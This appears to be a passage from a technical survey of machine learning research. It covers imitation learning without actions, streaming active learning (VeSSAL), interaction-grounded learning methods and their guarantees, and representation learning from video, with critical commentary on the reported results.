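They tested the method on simulated walking and running, using one expert recording that didn't include the expert's actions. After two million steps, the version that learns its rewards from all of the agent's past behaviour reached 93% to 101% of the expert's score across five simulated bodies. f-IRL, probably the strongest earlier method, reached 71% to 101%. The new method did much better than f-IRL with the ant and the humanoid but worse with the two-legged walker, and it generally needed less practice.

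Two harder tasks were opening a door and turning a pen in a robot hand. None of the earlier methods that learn without seeing the demonstrator's actions could do either, and the new method also struggled with automatic rankings alone. It solved both once it had rankings of ten extra attempts. But Sikchi and colleagues produced those rankings with the simulator's true reward function, which imitation learning is supposed to do without, and the earlier methods did not get them. On the door task, the new method still worked when 60% of the ranking information was noise. This is encouraging for rankings by people, although people's mistakes may be less random than simulated noise.

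### Asking for a label on the spot

At Microsoft, Saran worked on another way to save people effort, *active learning*, in which a program chooses the examples that a person should label. Most such methods for neural networks search the whole collection before choosing. A headset that learns to recognise objects in someone's home can't do this, because the wearer can easily name the object in their hand but not one they put down three hours ago.

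VeSSAL, the method that Saran, Yousefi and colleagues (2023), in *Streaming Active Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, proposed, decides as each example arrives. It first takes the network's best guess at the label and calculates the *gradient* g, which is how the last layer of the network would change if the guess were right. A long gradient usually means that the network is uncertain. VeSSAL then compares the gradient with those of the examples it has already chosen, which it summarises in a matrix Σ:

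score = gᵀ Σ⁻¹ g

The score is high when the gradient is long and points in a direction that the chosen examples do not cover. Suppose there are only two directions, one for mugs and one for lamps, and the program has already asked about several mugs. Σ⁻¹ might divide the squared length by 4 in the mug direction and by 1 in the lamp direction. An uncertain mug with a gradient of length 2 scores 4/4 = 1, while an equally uncertain lamp scores 4/1 = 4. If the network is surer about the lamp and its gradient has length 1, the lamp's score drops to 1.

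To keep to a label budget, VeSSAL turns the score into a probability of asking:

p = q × score / average score so far

q is the share of examples that the person is willing to label. If q is 2% and the average score is 2, VeSSAL selects the uncertain lamp for labeling with 4% probability and the mug with 1% probability. It recalculates the average with the current Σ after each choice, because every new label changes how novel the other examples are.

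Saran and colleagues tested VeSSAL on three standard image collections and on 11,899 headset images of 43 kinds of household object. It did better overall than every method except BADGE, which examines all the data before choosing. On their poster, they describe VeSSAL as having "up to 5x" more predictive power than asking for labels at regular intervals. They measured how many labels each method needed to reach the same accuracy, so at best VeSSAL needed a fifth as many. They ran each experiment only three times and used a lenient threshold, at about the 10% significance level, for calling one method better.

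The test was also easier than the situation that motivated it. Examples that VeSSAL passed over returned in the next round, so it could still select them. For the headset data, the researchers trained on the first 80% of each encounter with an object and tested on the last 20%, so a network could do well by recognising the same mug on the same table a few seconds later.

The labels already existed, so every question could be answered immediately without burdening anyone. Saran and colleagues note that asking about something at the edge of a person's vision could distract them from what they are doing, but VeSSAL treats all questions as equally burdensome. Conditions were also favourable for the Atari players, whose game paused at every frame until they pressed a key. This gave them time to look at everything important before they acted. Someone pouring boiling water has no such pause, and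 benchmark scores don't measure how much of the useful gaze information would remain without it.

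## Theory and its tests: hidden rewards and unlabelled video

VeSSAL needs a person to supply labels, and imitation learning needs demonstrations, but many systems get neither. For example, a news app that shows someone an article may record a click, a long pause or nothing at all, and has to improve its choices without direct data on whether the reader liked the article.

### Learning from a reward nobody reveals

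If readers gave an honest score to each article they were shown, the app would face a *contextual bandit*, a one-step decision problem. In each round it observes a context x (the reader), picks an action a (an article) and receives a reward r (the score). It receives no score for the articles it didn't pick, so it has to try different ones.

Xie, Langford and colleagues introduced *interaction-grounded learning* (IGL) in *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021), before Saran worked on it. In IGL, the reward is *latent*, meaning that it exists but the learner can't observe it. The learner receives only some feedback y, such as a click, a gesture or a brain signal. Hu, Farnia and Leung point out in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2024) that the problem would become a contextual bandit if the learner could observe the reward. Because it can't, it has to find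 both a policy and a *decoder*, a function ψ that turns feedback into an estimated reward.

This is impossible without further assumptions. Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*, show why with an extreme case in which the feedback only repeats the context and the action, as in "reader 12 saw article 7". The records are identical whether reader 12 loves article 7 or hates it, so any algorithm that succeeds in one case must fail in the other, however much data it has. Each version of IGL therefore starts from an assumption about where feedback comes from.

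### Feedback that depends only on the reward

The 2021 paper assumes that, given the reward, the feedback does not depend on the context or the action. This might hold for a smart speaker whose owner complains in the same way about every bad answer.

The learner can't simply maximise the decoded reward, because a decoder that calls all feedback good would win. Xie and colleagues instead maximise the gap between a policy π and one known to be bad, such as choosing at random. Under their assumption, this gap splits into two factors:

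V(π, ψ) − V(π_bad, ψ) = (V(π) − V(π_bad)) × Δψ

V(π, ψ) is the average decoded reward, V(π) is the average true reward, and Δψ is how much higher the decoder scores good feedback than bad. A decoder that labels all feedback as good has Δψ = 0 and gains nothing.

Suppose there are ten actions and only one is right. The best policy with a correct decoder scores (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9. A policy that is always wrong, with a decoder that inverts all feedback, scores (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1. The correct solution scores higher because random choices are usually wrong. With two actions, both solutions score 0.5, so the method can't distinguish them.

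They tested the method on recognising handwritten digits. The learner guessed a digit and received a picture of a one if it was right or a zero if it was wrong, without being told what either picture meant. It reached 82.2% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for a contextual bandit that received the reward and 90.6% for ordinary training with labels.

Sorting the feedback pictures into two groups would also have solved that task, but it doesn't work in general. Xie and colleagues describe ten environments, each using a different digit for "right" and the other nine for "wrong". With random guesses, all ten digits appear equally often in every environment, so the learner can't tell from the pictures alone which digit means "right". It also has to use the contexts and actions that preceded them.

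### Feedback that also contains the action

In many applications the action changes the feedback directly. If a computer displays a number to someone in a brain scanner, the scan reflects both the number and the person's reaction to it. A self-recalibrating eye tracker has the same problem, because each correction changes later gaze readings. EyeO uses a fixed rule to interpret these readings instead of learning what they mean.

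The 2022 method, AI-IGL, allows feedback to depend on the action as well as the reward, but still not on the context. Xie and colleagues use an example with ten contexts and ten actions to show that the older objective fails in this setting. The right action is the one whose number matches the context. The feedback is (a + R) mod 10, where a is the action's number and R is 1 for a right action and 0 for a wrong one.

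The best policy always matches the context, so its feedback is spread evenly over the ten possible values, just as it is with random choices. The two policies therefore have the same average decoded reward with any decoder, and the old objective gives the best policy a score of 0.

A policy that always picks action 1 is wrong in nine contexts out of ten, and in those nine the feedback is 1. A decoder that outputs 1 for that feedback and 0 for any other averages 0.9 under this policy and 0.1 under random choice. The useless policy therefore scores 0.8, the difference between the two averages, which is higher than the best policy's score.

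The paper gives 0.9 instead of 0.8, using a decoder that responds to feedback 2. That calculation treats action 1 as correct in every context. Feedback 2 appears only a tenth of the time under this policy, the same as under random choice, so pairing the policy with that decoder scores 0. The conclusion still holds because the decoder for feedback 1 provides the counterexample.

AI-IGL avoids the problem by handling each action separately, in two steps. The first is *contrastive*, meaning that it compares real pairs of data with shuffled ones. For one action, the learner trains a function f that predicts the reward from the context and a decoder ψ that estimates it from the feedback. It could make them agree perfectly by having both always output 0. To prevent this, the method asks them to agree on real pairs of context and feedback and to disagree when the pairs are shuffled:

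loss = average of (f − ψ)² on real pairs − average of (f − ψ)² on shuffled pairs

This equals −2 times the covariance of f and ψ, so the loss is low when they rise and fall together. For a fixed action, only the reward links the context to the feedback, so the decoder does best by separating rewarded rounds from unrewarded ones. For action 1 in the example, it learns that feedback 2 comes with context 1 and feedback 1 comes with the other nine contexts.

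The decoder's output doesn't show which group is good, since swapping the labels of both functions leaves the loss unchanged. The second step, *symmetry breaking*, uses outside knowledge that a baseline policy earns a reward with this action less than half the time. If the decoder labels more than half of those rounds good, the method reverses the labels. Feedback 1 follows action 1 in 90% of random rounds, so it must mean failure. An ordinary contextual bandit algorithm can then learn from the decoded rewards.

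Xie and colleagues prove that the resulting policy approaches the best one as data accumulates, although the amount of data in their guarantee grows at least with the cube of the number of actions. They tested AI-IGL on classification datasets and on simulated brain scans:

| Method | Accuracy on 271 datasets | Accuracy on the 83 large datasets | Brain signals, 1% noise | Brain signals, 10% noise |
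|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual bandit with visible reward | 58.0% | 58.4% | | |
| AI-IGL | 35.7% | 50.1% | 89.1% | 64.3% |
| 2021 method | 15.7% | 11.9% | 32.6% | 33.3% |
| Always the same answer | 25.3% | 22.6% | | |

The large datasets have at least 70,000 examples each. AI-IGL did well on them, but the averages imply that it scored only about 29% on the other 188 datasets, where always giving the same answer scores about 26%. The 2021 method did worse than a constant answer in both columns. This fits the ten-action example, where its objective favours a constant action regardless of its quality.

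The feedback in the classification test was also much cleaner than anything a person would produce. It consisted of two numbers, the action and the reward, with nothing obscuring them, though the learner still had to work out what they meant.

In the harder brain test, software based on real scans simulated a person who imagines a 7, 8 or 9, sees the computer's guess and judges whether it matches. The feedback mixed the signals for seeing and judging across 64 points in the brain. The older method did no better than chance, about 33%, while AI-IGL learned a good deal even at 10% noise. This was only a simulation, however, and a real person's signals might drift or depend on the number imagined, which would break the assumption about context.

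### Feedback that depends on the user

AI-IGL would suit a recommender system only if everyone reacted to content in the same way. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that people don't. In one study, older users clicked on recommendations more than three times as often as younger ones. In another, readers clicked on news articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time.

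Their method, IGL-P, presented at a conference in 2023, assumes that feedback depends on the user and the reward but not on the item. One user may share items they like and another may linger on them, as long as each responds the same way to every item they like.

Comparing contexts no longer helps, because a click may mean different things from different users. IGL-P instead trains a model to guess which item the system showed, given the user and the reaction. The researchers call this *inverse kinematics*, after the calculation that works out a robot's movement from its result. The idea is that a reaction can help identify the item only by reflecting what the user thought of it.

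The derivation assumes that feedback fully reveals the user's state and that most reactions to random items are neutral (r = 0). For a neutral reaction, Bayes' rule gives:

P(a | y, x) = P(a | x) × P(r = 0 | a, x) / P(r = 0 | x)

The numerator of the fraction is at most 1 and the denominator is more than 1/2, so the fraction is less than 2. A neutral reaction therefore can't make an item more than twice as probable as before, and any reaction that does isn't neutral.

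Suppose the app picks one of ten articles at random, so each has a probability of 0.1. The reader shares the one they like and ignores the other nine. If the reader ignores the app's pick, the probability that it was any particular one of those nine rises only to 1/9, or about 0.11. If the reader shares it, the probability that it was the liked article rises to 1. The rule flags anything above 0.2, so it flags the share without any prior information about what sharing means.

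But if a reader reacts to only one article, and does so because it made them furious, the same rule would flag that reaction. With two states, IGL-P treats every flagged reaction as satisfaction. When Maghakian and colleagues tried IGL-P on real recommendation data, it sometimes maximised feedback that was obviously negative. In a simulation, it swung between pleasing and annoying users.

They therefore added a third state, dissatisfaction (r = −1), and gave the learner one signal that is definitely negative, such as a dislike button. Users don't have to press it every time. If dissatisfied users press it one time in five, each dislike counts as −5 and each of the other four reactions counts as +1, so the average for a disliked item is −0.2, just below the 0 for an ignored one. IGL-P learned users' preferences in a simulation with this rate of dislikes. The drawback is that a person has to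 define the meaning of at least one signal, which the original form of IGL was meant to avoid.

### News readers and an image recommender

Maghakian and colleagues simulated news recommendation using 2016 Facebook posts from ABC News, CBS News, CNN, Fox News and *The New York Times*. They treated each outlet's readers as one type of user and the "angry" reaction as definitely negative. They compared three-state IGL-P with two policies modelled on rewards that Facebook had used, one that maximised emoji reactions and one that maximised comments.

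IGL-P performed consistently across all five groups. The emoji policy ended up maximising dissatisfaction among CBS and CNN readers, who often used emoji to express it, and the comment policy did the same among readers of the other three outlets. The researchers present this as evidence that personalised rewards make recommendations fairer. But the simulated readers' reactions were drawn from probabilities that depended only on their group and the hidden reward, as IGL-P assumes. The researchers had also estimated that reward partly from the posts' reaction counts. The test therefore shows what happens if Facebook readers fit IGL-P's assumption, without testing the assumption itself.

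The other test used millions of logged interactions from an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users. Its existing policy used a reward that engineers had built by hand. In this table, 1 means the same rate as that policy, and the brackets contain 95% confidence intervals:

| Method | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGL-P, three states | 1.067 (0.999–1.152) | 1.029 (0.985–1.054) | 1.072 (0.751–1.274) |
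| IGL-P, two states | 1.005 (0.926–1.091) | 0.949 (0.914–0.988) | 1.337 (1.141–1.557) |

The two-state version clearly produced more dislikes and fewer likes. The paper's table caption calls the three-state version equivalent to the hand-built reward, but the discussion says it outperforms that reward. All three of its intervals include 1, so the test found no difference between the two, which is a weaker result than equivalence. The true effect on dislikes could be anything from a 25% fall to a 27% rise. Matching a hand-tuned reward without the tuning would still be useful.

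A second table, from different dates, complicates this. It compares three-state IGL-P with a policy that maximises clicks, and IGL-P did far better on dislikes (0.918 against 1.311). According to the caption, the click policy is the baseline, but a baseline's scores should all be 1, and the click policy's aren't. If the baseline is instead the hand-built reward, IGL-P beat it in this period, with about 8% fewer dislikes and 3% more likes, and both intervals exclude 1. The claim in the discussion depends on the hand-built reward being the baseline.

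Maghakian and colleagues acknowledge that a person's feedback can also depend on the content. For example, someone may tap "sad" on an obituary they were glad to read. The researchers consider the problem intractable if there are no limits on how feedback can depend on the user and the content, but they hope a more restricted form of dependence will be manageable.

### Guarantees and longer tasks

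IGL-P had no proof that it works with finite data. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) gave the first such guarantee, for two states, in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*. Mineiro was a co-author, but Saran was not. Zhang and colleagues found that the hard cut-off lets a small error in the model reverse the reward. With a threshold of 0.2, an estimated probability of 0.19 gives a reward of 0, while 0.21 gives a reward of 1. They replaced the cut-off with a ramp that rises gradually from 0 to 1. With exact probabilities, the ramp never overestimates the reward and is correct for the best action, so maximising it leads to the best policy.

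They guarantee that *regret*, the total reward lost compared with always following the best policy, grows no faster than about T^(2/3) over T rounds. The bound on average loss per round therefore shrinks, but halving it takes eight times as many rounds.

In a digit test where the feedback depended on the context, their better algorithm reached 90.3% accuracy with the ramp and 89.4% with the hard cut-off. They call the improvement clear, but the standard deviations across four runs were about four points, so the theory supports the ramp better than this result does. They also trained a language model to choose among five answers using written reactions, though another language model wrote the reactions.

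All of this work concerned single decisions, but a chatbot may ask several questions before a user reacts. In February 2026, Zhang, Luo and colleagues extended the approach to tasks with several steps and feedback only at the end, in *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback*. The learner must first discover how to reach the possible final situations often enough to interpret the feedback there. This raises the upper bound on regret to about T^(3/4), where T is the number of episodes, so halving the bound on average regret takes sixteen times as many episodes. If every action in a final situation is equally good, the learner can't infer that situation's value from the feedback, so a designer has to supply it.

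Their method earned about 0.7 per episode in a small artificial task where the best possible average was 0.729. In two-turn restaurant and film booking dialogues, it reached 0.95 out of 1. These results on short tasks are encouraging, but they don't test whether people's feedback on a long conversation depends only on how it ends.

### What video leaves out

An IGL learner doesn't see rewards, but it knows its own actions. Recordings of people playing games are plentiful but include neither rewards nor actions. *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Saran and colleagues, 2024) examines when such video can prepare an agent for reinforcement learning. The agent first uses the video to learn an *encoder*, which reduces each frame to a compact description. It then freezes the encoder and learns a policy from the descriptions.

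A good encoder keeps what matters for decisions, such as the agent's position, and drops the rest. Misra and colleagues analysed three ways to train one:

- An *autoencoder* reconstructs the frame from its description.
- *Forward modelling* predicts a later frame.
- *Temporal contrastive learning* judges whether a second frame really follows the first or comes from another video.

Whether these methods work depends on the type of noise. Independent noise, like static on a screen, is new in every frame. *Exogenous* noise, like geese walking across the background, is correlated over time but unaffected by the agent's actions.

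When the only noise is independent from frame to frame, Misra and colleagues prove that forward modelling and temporal contrastive learning both recover the underlying states. Static in one frame doesn't help predict the next, so encoding it doesn't improve the predictions. The video required grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and the practice needed afterwards doesn't depend on how complex the encoder is. The proof requires videos that cover every situation the agent could reach, players who don't act on the noise, and states that lead to distinguishable futures. The players don't need to be good or even attempt the same task. Whether autoencoders have a similar guarantee is an open question.

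The positions of geese, by contrast, do help predict the next frame. Suppose a video shows nine identical mazes in a three-by-three grid, each with someone walking through it. The agent will control one of the walkers, but it can't tell which without recorded actions, so a safe encoder has to keep track of all nine. If each walker has ten possible positions, the encoder must distinguish a billion combinations instead of ten, and that number grows exponentially with the number of mazes.

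Misra and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. An encoder with at most 2^(1/(4ε) − 1) possible descriptions will, in some environment, leave the agent more than ε short of the best policy. For ε = 0.01, that is 2^24, or about 17 million descriptions. More video or practice doesn't help, although an agent can learn efficiently in the same environments with recorded actions.

This is a worst-case result for compact encoders that stay frozen. An agent that could keep adjusting its encoder during practice might discover which maze it controls. Misra and colleagues also expect video to work better when the agent's own state is the most useful information for predicting the next frame.

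They tested the methods in a grid world, where the agent has to reach a key, and in two versions of a 3D shooting game. To add exogenous noise, they overlaid ten coloured diamonds that moved along fixed paths. Without the diamonds, forward modelling and temporal contrastive learning both led to successful policies, while the autoencoder did well in the basic shooting game but not in the grid world.

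With moving diamonds, temporal contrastive learning failed completely, probably because the diamonds' paths were enough to tell whether two frames belonged together. Forward modelling still worked but did much worse in the grid world, and it deteriorated further as the diamonds became larger or more numerous. When the diamonds jumped to random places in every frame, as independent noise, forward modelling's performance fell only slightly. These results match the theory's predictions of which kind of noise harms learning. They can't confirm that the penalty is exponential, and forward modelling's partial success suggests that ordinary scenes may be easier than the mazes.

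ACRO, an earlier method that had access to the actions, performed best throughout. It trains its encoder by predicting which action the agent took between two frames, much as IGL-P predicts the item from the reaction. The diamonds move the same way whatever the agent does, so they don't help with that prediction and the encoder can ignore them. A few recorded actions may help a lot, since an earlier Minecraft system, which Misra and colleagues cite, learned from a small set of labelled videos how to fill in the missing actions in a much larger set.
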